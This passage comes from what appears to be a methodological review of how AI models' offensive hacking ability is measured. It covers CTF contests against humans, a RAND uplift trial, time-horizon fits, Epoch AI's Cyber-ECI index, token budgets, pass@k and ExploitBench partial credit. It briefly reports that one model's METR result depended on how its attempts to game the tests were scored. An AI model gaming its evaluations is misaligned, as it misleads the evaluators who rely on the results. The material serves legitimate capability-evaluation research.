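Neurogrid also had a separate field for human teams. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 958 human-only teams and 120 human-supervised AI teams attempted at least one of its 36 tasks. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. Hack The Box found the largest advantage, 3.89 times, on medium tasks. The best human team solved all 36 tasks, and the best AI team solved 32. Teams chose which field to enter, so some of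 the overall gap may come from casual entrants in the human field. The comparison among top teams is probably fairer.

Tang and colleagues' university contest had the best protection against contamination. Its 17 puzzles were written for the event with a security firm's help, so no model could have trained on their solutions. While the human teams competed for 24 hours, the researchers ran four agent scaffolds with three Claude models each and allowed up to three attempts per task. The best combination, a proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 tasks and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points. It ran for about four hours, cost about $95, and would have placed second among the human teams. Sonnet 4.5 in the Cybench scaffold solved only three tasks.

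Tang and colleagues were studying how people work with AI, and 41 of the 95 participants used an assistant that gave them access to the same Claude models. The agent therefore came second in a field where many of the people also had help from AI.

### RAND's trial and re-test

A randomised trial can separate what people do alone from what they do with AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of one that AISI commissioned from RAND, a research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked on three attack chains, each covering an operation from beginning to end. Half had access to leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. The participants ranged from novices to technically skilled people, but they were not expert attackers.

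AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. On the easiest chain, completion rates were higher with AI by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Novices who finished were 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this difference wasn't significant either. With 157 people divided by skill and by access, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Refusals also hindered participants with AI, half of whom had at least one request turned down. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

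RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had up to eight hours. The person operating Claude Code supplied no real security knowledge and intervened only when a process hung.

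These two results differ both in how new the models were and in how they were used, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed. The trial's participants typed questions into a chatbot and carried out the answers themselves, while Claude Code ran its own commands. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time by building on progress that another had left on the target, so not all the runs were independent.

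The re-test shows the risk of using human results as a difficulty scale. When almost no one finishes a task in eight hours, the results give only a lower limit on the human solve time, and in this case that limit would have suggested that the tasks were well out of reach. The comparison might look different with experts, whose times RAND did not measure. But the trial's control group has one advantage over nearly all recent contest data, because RAND decided who had access to AI.

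### How AI use changes the human record

Contest organisers rarely have that control. The longest data series comes from picoCTF, the Carnegie Mellon University contest behind InterCode-CTF. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, analysed six years of it:

| Year | Hard tasks solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | Points between 1st and 50th place |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 |
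| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 |

The median first solve time for hard tasks was between 40 and 340 minutes in the earlier years, but only 5 minutes in 2026. The contest had become saturated in the same sense as an AI test, since the top 50 teams all solved every task and differed only in their finishing times.

Kearns and colleagues could not see which tools players used, and the tasks change from year to year, but they consider AI the most plausible main cause because the break was abrupt and appeared at every level, including among first-time entrants. Macaulay and colleagues have more direct evidence from other contests. At DiceCTF in 2026, teams that were first to solve medium tasks openly credited their agents. At a European contest in October 2025, one team reportedly spent about $8,000 on model use. Before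 a university contest for beginners, the organisers told Macaulay and colleagues that language models weren't much help and no policy was needed. An agent they built afterwards solved twenty of the tasks in under ten minutes.

The evidence from corporate contests is less clear. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that the median solve in the company's annual business contest came 1,564 minutes after the start in 2024, 978 in 2025 and 827 in 2026. Most of the drop came between 2024 and 2025, before agents were in wide use, and Hack The Box warns that the mix of tasks and competitors changed. In 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams had an account registered as an agent, but such accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags. That figure is a minimum for AI's involvement, because players can also consult a model from an ordinary account.

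A first solve time from 2026 may therefore be the time of a person, an agent or both. Using it as a human baseline is partly circular, because it compares a new model with slightly older ones. It also biases estimates of the new model's ability downward. If an agent solves a hard task in five minutes, the task is recorded as a five-minute task, and a model that solves it later gets almost no credit.

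Solve times from older contests are more reliable, although players were already using GPT-4 on some puzzles in 2023, when several of Cybench's source contests took place. A year later, the models in Cybench's first evaluation still could not solve tasks that had taken humans more than 11 minutes, so the longer times must mostly reflect human work. However, the tasks with reliable times have had public solutions for years, and models may have trained on them. New tasks avoid that problem but lack a reliable human time unless testers pay experts to attempt them under supervision.

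### The dispute over open contests

*The CTF scene is dead* (2026) argues that open online contests no longer work. Its author competed in the international top ten until the end of 2025. The essay identifies Claude Opus 4.5 as the turning point, after which a team could start one agent per task, let them run for an hour, then look at what remained. Rankings came to depend on automation and on how many tokens a team could afford. The essay points out that chess players train with engines but may not use them during a match. Such bans are almost impossible to enforce online, and tasks designed to confuse agents tend to be unpleasant for people as well.

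The hardest contests are the main counterexample. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI could not solve most tasks at hxp or DEF CON on its own, and that dynamic scoring protected the ranking there. When every team's agents solve the same tasks, those tasks fall towards their minimum value, and the tasks the agents could not solve decide the winner. The essay counters that very few people reach such finals, and that they get there through easier qualifiers, which agents can solve. The essay seems right about the contests most people play, which are the ones that produced enough data to be useful as baselines.

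*CTFs and AI* reports that 80% of those who filled in a feedback form at the 2026 Ph0wn contest held no grudge against AI. That is good for the contest, but it doesn't make solve times a better record of human performance, since 30% said they just wanted to win, with or without AI.

Organisers have tried several remedies. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids every use of language models, including code completion. UMassCTF (2026) created a separate "Old Fashioned" division. In *Chain of Thought F's everybody*, Apvrille and Cauquil describe attempts to detect or block AI traffic, as well as other measures such as watching screens or asking for a written solution instead of a flag, and they think all of these have limits. Macaulay and colleagues want organisers to decide first whether a contest is meant to find the fastest route to a flag or to develop human skill, and then choose rules that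 fit.

Others would change the format. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues favour attack-and-defence contests. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, is sceptical because those contests reward preparation and scoring tricks, which AI can speed up further. Debono's employer, the security company OtterSec, has offered $100,000 for new formats. Debono objects to puzzles because each is either solved or not, so everyone whose AI can solve one gets the same score. Debono's alternative was a shooting game in which teams wrote bots and competed to win the most matches. It spread the teams out well, but Debono doesn't yet know how to do the same for web security or cryptography.

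Scoring of this kind could save the leaderboard, but it wouldn't help AI testers much because it produces win rates rather than solve times. Supervised on-site contests that ban AI, which Debono lists only as a stopgap, would be more useful to testers. These contests would have far fewer entrants than an online one, but their organisers could vouch that the times were human.

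## Placing models on one scale: time horizons and combined indices

When testers know reliably how long each task takes a human, they can condense a model's results on dozens of tasks into a single number. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the nonprofit evaluator METR posts its latest measurements, defines a time horizon as how long humans take on tasks that a model is expected to complete at a given success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the time the model spends on them, and METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

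Time horizons are appealing largely because non-specialists can understand them. Peters (2025) argues in *Extending cyber task horizons* that a policymaker will understand the claim that models "can sustain a 6-minute offensive task half the time". The main alternative is a combined index, which merges scores from many tests and doesn't require human completion times, but its units mean nothing on their own. Either method can put models from different years on one scale, but both have problems when the strongest models solve nearly every task.

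### The time-horizon curve

The horizon comes from a logistic curve that relates success to human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the AI model's 50% horizon and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic model from the first section, with log₂ h as the AI model's ability and log₂ t as the task's difficulty. But difficulty is now estimated from human times instead of AI models' results, and each AI model has its own slope.

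Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 0.6. The model has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, 35% for a two-hour task and 14% for an eight-hour task. At the 80% horizon, P is 0.8, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln 4, about 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 halvings shorter than an hour, or about 12 minutes. If b were 1.2, the 80% horizon would be about 27 minutes. So when two models have the same 50% horizon, one can still be much more reliable than the other on short tasks, and a 50% horizon from one study can't be compared directly with an 80% horizon from another.

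METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the fit, which uses natural logarithms (this changes only the scale of the slope). Each model attempts every task several times, and the software finds the values of h and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Tasks that closely resemble many others in the suite get less weight. To compute the error bars, METR repeatedly resamples the task families, tasks and attempts at random and refits the curve each time.

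The curve describes average success across tasks, and a model's success rate on an individual task is often far from that average. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why a perfect record gives no horizon

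If a model solves every task, the search for the best h never ends. Each success becomes more probable as h rises, and there are no failures to pull h back down. Take ten tasks of eight hours each, a slope fixed at 0.6, and a model that solves all ten:

| Assumed 50% horizon | Chance of solving one task | Chance of solving all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.1% |
| 80 hours | 88% | 28% |
| 800 hours | 98.2% | 83% |
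| 8,000 hours | 99.7% | 98% |

The last column keeps rising towards 100%, so no finite horizon fits best. The results do set a lower limit on the horizon. With this slope, a model with a 27-hour horizon would solve all ten only one time in twenty, so shorter horizons are implausible.

Even the lower limit depends on the slope, which a tester can't estimate from a perfect record either. A model with a 10-hour horizon and a very steep slope of 6 would solve all ten tasks 26% of the time, almost as often as the model with an 80-hour horizon in the table. A tester can tell the two apart only with tasks long enough that one model starts to fail.

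Real models seldom have perfect records because they occasionally fail an easy task. The fitting software then returns a finite horizon, but improving a model's record can lower it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in METR's software suite. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. Without failures on short tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply, which nearly doubled the 80% horizon but lowered the 50% one. For a model that has nearly saturated the suite, failures on easy tasks can therefore change the 50% horizon by hours.

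### AISI's estimates

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the method to the institute's short hacking tasks. It reports 80% horizons with models capped at 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizons of the leading models were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. The first rate means almost a threefold increase in a year, and the second almost sixfold. The February estimate rests on few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks over the same period.

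Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reached the limit of the suite. Only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. The upper error bars for both models became very large because the suite has no tasks long enough to show where the models begin to fail.

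Both models were clearly ahead of the February trend. At one doubling every 4.7 months, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 12 hours would take about 26 months, but Mythos Preview was solving the 12-hour task by the following spring. That comparison overstates the jump if Sonnet 4.5 was below the trend. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an exception or the start of a faster trend. Its suite can't show which, since a model twice as capable as Mythos Preview would get the same results on the longest tasks.

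Without the token cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons. The cap makes the tasks harder, so AISI can keep measuring horizons for a while, but the results then depend partly on how efficiently a model uses tokens. The newest models gain the most from larger budgets, so the capped trend probably understates how fast their full ability is growing.

The human times are another weak point, especially for the six longest tasks, for which AISI has only a few timings. In METR's own suite, about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks in a suite are more likely to have overestimated times, because overestimation helps to put them there. METR's rough correction for this lowers the 50% horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything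 from 0% to 60%. If AISI's horizons needed the same 30% cut, they would fall by about half a doubling, or two and a half months of progress at the February rate. The noise therefore matters a great deal for a claim about a particular model, but much less for the claim that horizons have grown quickly.

### From six minutes to three hours

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) began an independent line of work. It covered five test suites with tasks from half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and horizons were doubling about every five months. Peters later listed the study's weaknesses: each model had one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates, and all the longer tasks were CTFs.

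Peters then founded a small research group, Lyptus Research, to extend the study. The group published *Offensive Cyber Time Horizons* in April 2026, according to its funding appeal, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*. Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*. The new study drew on seven suites, including Cybench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, and ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the human times for 291 tasks. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. The two strongest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. GLM-5, the newest open-weight model in the study, was 5.7 months behind the closed models, in line with AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months.

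The jump from 6 minutes to about 3 hours is much larger than either trend predicts. The two sets of models are roughly eight months apart. With a doubling time of five months, the horizon would have grown about threefold in that period, but it grew about thirtyfold. The remaining factor of ten must come from faster progress or from the new method. The method probably accounts for much of it, because the earlier human estimates relied on the record times of the fastest contest teams.

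An error of this kind affects the length of the horizon more than its growth. If every human time in a suite is ten times too short, every model's horizon is also ten times too short, and the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length would distort the trend. This is a good reason to trust the doubling times, about four to six months across these studies for recent years, more than any single figure in hours.

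A model's horizon also depends on its token budget, so a horizon reported without the budget means little. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 3-hour horizons applied to a budget of two million tokens. With ten million, the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the study's own rate.

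It also means few tasks were still hard enough to test the models. In the discussion below the Lyptus Research appeal, Peters writes that the dataset "would certainly be saturated at higher token budgets". Joel Becker, who recommended the funding, praised the quality of the human times but guessed that the newest models would saturate all the tasks, and urged the group to build "dramatically harder" ones. Peters was more interested in pitting models against human professionals in real engagements, partly because writing good hacking tasks requires deeper expertise than the group has.

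### METR's upper limit

METR's own suite approached saturation at about the same time. It consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so it is not a test of offensive skill, but it shows how the method performs with more tasks and more human timings. Most of the tasks behind the first estimates took people eight hours or less. METR released a larger version in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes that version as "nearly saturated".

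When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so a few tasks could change a leading model's result substantially. When METR left out the tasks whose solutions are public, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks at which the model was unusually good. The choice of curve alone could also change the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, then the strongest model tested on the suite, by a factor of about 1.5. By June, METR (2026) had also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR scored attempts to game the tests.

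METR responded by adding much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that call for judgment and have no automatic check. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If so, the new tasks have raised the ceiling well past 16 hours. But the method now depends most on the human times for long tasks, which are its least certain data, because long tasks are the most expensive to time and the times for the new ones are at least partly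 estimates.

### How a combined index works

A combined index doesn't need human times. Epoch AI calculates a general one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from nearly 40 tests, and in June 2026 it built a version for hacking, the Cyber-ECI, from about fifteen. The general index gives each AI model one ability score and gives each test a difficulty and a steepness:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

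The unknowns on the right are estimated jointly from every published score of a model on a test. Epoch AI explains that a test with a steep curve saturates quickly because a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score, while a test with a shallow curve can distinguish between models over a wider range of ability.

Not every model has to take every test, provided that some models link the tests together. Suppose two tests both have a steepness of 1:

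| Model | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | not run |
| B | 98% | 30% |
| C | not run | 60% |

The formula puts B 1.7 units above A on the older test, and C 1.3 units above B on the newer one. C is therefore about 2.9 units above A, although A and C have no test in common. In the same way, an index can compare a 2024 model tested only on Cybench with a 2026 model never tested on it.

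The different scoring rules also matter less here than in a direct comparison of percentages, because scoring a test at pass@16 only makes it count as an easier test in the fit, as long as everyone who runs it uses the same rule.

Faulty tasks need a separate correction, because the curve is fitted on the assumption that a strong enough model will approach 100%. If a third of the tasks are impossible, failures on them will wrongly lower the estimates of models' ability. Epoch AI corrects for this by dividing each score by the benchmark's estimated effective ceiling. It sets the ceiling for CyberGym at 95%, which raises Mythos Preview's score from 83.1% to 87.5%. For ExploitGym, which tests exploit building on 898 real vulnerabilities, it sets the ceiling at 65%, so about 584 successes count as a perfect score.

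The exact cap hardly matters for ExploitGym. Epoch AI got similar results with any cap of 50% or more, which implies that the models' scores were well below that level. The cap matters more for CyberGym, because the best scores are close to the ceiling. Epoch AI suspects that its 95% cap for CyberGym is too high and that the test is essentially saturated. If the true ceiling were 84%, the corrected score for Mythos Preview would be 99% instead of 87.5%. With a steepness of 1, that would raise the ability implied by this test by 2.6 units. For scores near the ceiling, an error in the cap can therefore change the ability estimate by more than a real difference between models would.

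### Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5

The Cyber-ECI came out of a dispute about whether Mythos Preview deserved its reputation. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026, saying it was a leap in hacking ability. Three weeks later AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the two models performed almost equally well. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network, in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, and did better on a set of CTFs.

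A gap of one run in ten is very weak evidence that either model is better, and Mythos Preview's three successes came from an early, weaker checkpoint (a saved state of a model during its development). When AISI tested the stronger version, which Anthropic's partners had been using since April, it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in the same report. It also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had completed that network.

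Those numbers are suggestive but not conclusive, because two equally good models would differ by at least three successes out of ten about a quarter of the time on a network this difficult. Better evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger comes from ExploitGym and ExploitBench, two large new tests of exploit building on which the top scores were still well below the maximum.

On the Cyber-ECI, Epoch AI places the April version of Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If that trend had continued, the leading model would have reached the same score in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but both estimates use the same trend line and so share some of their uncertainty. The ranking of the two models is fairly secure, but the four-month gap between them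 is rough.

The early checkpoint was also close to GPT-5.5 in the index, so observers who saw little difference between the models were right about the version they had results for. Saturated tests don't fully explain their view. Some published figures, including METR's software horizon, still refer to this weaker version, so a model's name isn't enough to identify which version a tester measured.

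### Whether merging tests gets around saturation

Single tests tend to saturate within one to three years, and Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* presents the general index as an answer to this problem. But an index that combines fifteen tests still needs some hard ones that the strongest models have not saturated. Both the arithmetic and the history of the Cyber-ECI support this.

Merging saturated suites adds little information about the strongest models, because each suite contains almost none. In the example from the first section, it took about 730 tasks to tell apart two models that were 4 and 5 units above the tasks' difficulty. Merging fifteen saturated suites of 40 tasks each would give only 600 tasks, too few to separate the models reliably. One new suite of 40 tasks near the models' own level would be enough.

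Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead over the Cyber-ECI trend to newer, harder tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain). Mythos Preview scored 100% on SCONE-Bench. On its own, that result would push the model's ability estimate towards infinity, as a perfect record does to a time horizon, and only its imperfect scores on other tests hold the estimate down. The index's estimate for the strongest model therefore depends mainly on three or four of its fifteen tests.

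Those tests are also narrow. All 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and V8 also supplies part of ExploitGym. A point of ability at the lower end of the scale reflects skill at beginners' puzzles, while a point at the upper end mostly reflects skill at building exploits for browsers and operating systems, so a model that improved only at evading detection would hardly rise on the scale.

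The top of the scale does not cover finding vulnerabilities, because no unsaturated test is available, so "seven months ahead" is best read as a statement about exploit building. Counts of real discoveries are hard to interpret. By Epoch AI's count, serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. But the programme also provided up to $100 million in usage credits, and the rise may be due as much to the extra searching as to the better model.

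The index does provide continuity. A 30% score on a new test alone doesn't show how far models have come since 2024. Linking the test to older ones places the score on a trend, which can continue after developers stop running Cybench. Developers can also extend the scale privately. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, describes a version Anthropic used in assessing Mythos Preview that combines the company's internal tests, which outsiders can't check, with public ones.

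Measuring the strongest models requires a continuing supply of harder tests. Axios lists the security company Wiz and the testing company Vals AI among those building new offensive tests. Turing's *CyberStrike* (2026) introduced 200 tasks in August, on which the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 31.5%. Only 68 of those tasks are offensive, so the overall score would be a poor addition to an index of hacking ability unless Turing reported the offensive score separately. Low scores can rise within months. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, one of the harder tests in the Cyber-ECI, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Mythos 5 scored 36.7% in June. In November, Mythos 5.2 scored more than twice as high as either.

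A tester who introduces a harder suite should also run it on some models that the previous suite could still separate, even though those models no longer worry anyone. In the three-model example, A and C are linked only through B, which scored 98% on the older test. If B had scored 96% or 99% instead, a difference of about one task in 40, the estimated distance between A and C would have been 2.2 or 3.7 units. Running the newer test on A as well would avoid this problem if A could solve a fair share of it.

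## Budgets, repeated attempts, partial credit and cost

While harder tasks are being built, testers can learn more from existing ones by recording more than whether a model solved each task. Two models that solve the same tasks may use very different numbers of tokens, cost different amounts to run, and differ in how reliably they succeed on a second or third try. One model may also get much further than another on a task that both fail.

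### What larger token budgets reveal

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes a joint study with Irregular in which each organisation tested frontier models released up to and including November 2025 on part of its private task suite. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and acting. Attempts this long contain more text than a model can take in at once, so both organisations used tools that condense the earlier part of an attempt.

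Larger token budgets helped both old and new models, but the new ones gained more. Recent models productively used 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI measured its first time horizons with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and 50 million is 4.3 doublings above that. If the pattern held, the same gain again would require a billion tokens.

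Single runs were still cheap. AISI paid about $10 on average and never more than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest challenges approached $100. Repeated runs make an evaluation expensive. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model. AISI warns that its samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely, and that it can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model.

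In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analyse a larger set of AISI results: ten models, 71 CTFs and five attempts per task, again with 50 million tokens. They also ran tests in other fields. In general, newer models did better at large budgets because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. The researchers kept their scaffold deliberately simple, so tuning it to the tasks could probably improve the same models' results.

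Tight token caps hurt the strongest models most because long tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares human working time with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each task, across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time, though with a lot of scatter, and a task that takes a human an hour typically needed millions of tokens. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the most likely to separate the leading models.

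Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% time horizon of the leading models from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made the trend for models of the past year about 60% steeper, enough to shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the change in trend, because it is an extrapolation unless AISI has added tasks longer than its earlier maximum of 12 hours.

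### Choosing a cap

A tight budget cap keeps scores below the ceiling and comparable over time, but understates a model's ability. Raising the cap gives a better estimate of what the model could do for an attacker willing to spend more, but it pushes scores towards the ceiling and means they can no longer be compared with earlier results.

In July 2026, five months after Anthropic declared Cybench saturated, *Beyond Success Rate* ran it with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved only about three quarters of the puzzles. The limit made the models' scores differ again, but the differences partly reflected price and speed, which are poor measures of what a model can eventually solve.

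The study also replayed its recorded runs under a limit of $0.80, counting any run that had spent more as a failure. Moving from $0.80 to the full budget raised the score of Opus 4.8 by 18.8 percentage points, DeepSeek v4 Flash by 10.3 and GPT-5.5 by 2.6. GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.8 shrank from 36 points at $0.80 to 20 with the full budget, so almost half of the gap at $0.80 was due to the cap.

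Replaying runs in this way removes much of the need to choose a cap, because one set of runs with a generous cap also gives the scores for every smaller one. This holds as long as the model's behavior doesn't depend on its budget, and the agents in this study weren't told theirs. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of success against tokens and comparing generations of models at matched budgets. If two models both reach 100% at 50 million tokens, their success rates at smaller budgets may still differ. That difference reflects efficiency, though, and the model that uses fewer tokens won't necessarily be better at harder tasks.

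Testers also have to choose a unit for the budget. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) limits each attempt to 300 turns because a dollar limit penalises models with expensive tokens and a time limit penalises models on slow servers. Lee and Brumley note that under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, the number of turns varied about eightfold between models. Turns aren't a constant unit either, since the amount of text per turn varied about threefold between the models they tested. Another problem with a dollar limit is that it buys more computation each year as prices fall.

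### One attempt or several

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task in one attempt, and its attempts are independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so pass@10 is about 89%. In general, for a success rate of p per attempt:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This holds for a single task. For a whole suite, the result also depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks, as three imaginary models show:

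| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20% chance on every task | 20% | 59% | 89% |
| B: 50% chance on every task | 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| C: always solves a fifth of the tasks, never the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A and C have the same pass@1, but only A can solve almost any task with retries. The gap between A and B shrinks from 30 points at pass@1 to 11 at pass@10, so a suite scored by pass@10 will saturate sooner.

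Results from SRE-Bench, a reverse engineering test, resemble both patterns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%, and that Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists first-attempt scores of 88.0% for Astra and 55.9% for Sol. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance on every challenge, four independent attempts would have raised its score to 96%, so most of its first-attempt failures must have been on challenges where retrying didn't help. Nearly all of Astra's first-attempt failures were on challenges it could solve by retrying.

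On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, compared with 6 for Sol. On the scenarios each model could solve, Astra succeeded in about 66% of attempts and Sol in about 45%.

Laboratories choose k differently, even for the same test. Lee and Brumley combine three attempts per vulnerability on ExploitBench, and OpenAI combines five. Epoch AI instead charts the average over attempts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the best of eight attempts on a set of smart contracts. If one laboratory published A's pass@1 and another its pass@10, readers would see scores of 20% and 89% for the same model.

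A reader can't convert one figure into the other from the averages alone, because A and C would need different corrections. The conversion requires the number of successes on each task. If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate for any k up to n is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all failed. Two successes in ten attempts, for example, give a pass@2 of 38%.

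Even two pass@1 scores may not be comparable, because an "attempt" can include several answers. In AISI's large-budget runs, the scaffold reported whether the model had succeeded and let it continue if it hadn't, so one run had some of the advantages of several shorter ones.

The relevant metric depends on the threat. An attacker who can test exploits privately and discard the failures benefits from a high pass@k. But Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit against a real target, which makes reliability valuable.

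### Partial credit

ExploitBench gives partial credit. It scores attempts on each of 41 patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine using a ladder of 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers. The ladder runs from reaching the faulty code, in the lowest tier, to running code of the model's choosing, at the highest rung. A program checks every rung, so the score doesn't depend on a human or AI judge.

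Lee and Brumley tested nine models. The table gives the number of vulnerabilities, out of 41, on which five of them reached each level at least once in three attempts:

| Model | Reached faulty code | Triggered the fault | Limited control | Wider control | Top rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
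| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under pass-or-fail scoring, every model except Mythos Preview would have scored zero. The partial-credit ladder puts Opus 4.7 well above Haiku 4.5 and shows that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have slightly different strengths. Its lowest tier barely distinguishes the models. They receive the patch, which points to the faulty code, and all nine reached that code on at least 38 vulnerabilities.

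Small changes to the setup also affected the results. When the scaffold sent reminders during a run, GPT-5.5 gained limited control on 22 vulnerabilities instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. With OpenAI's own agent software, GPT-5.5 reached the top rung once.

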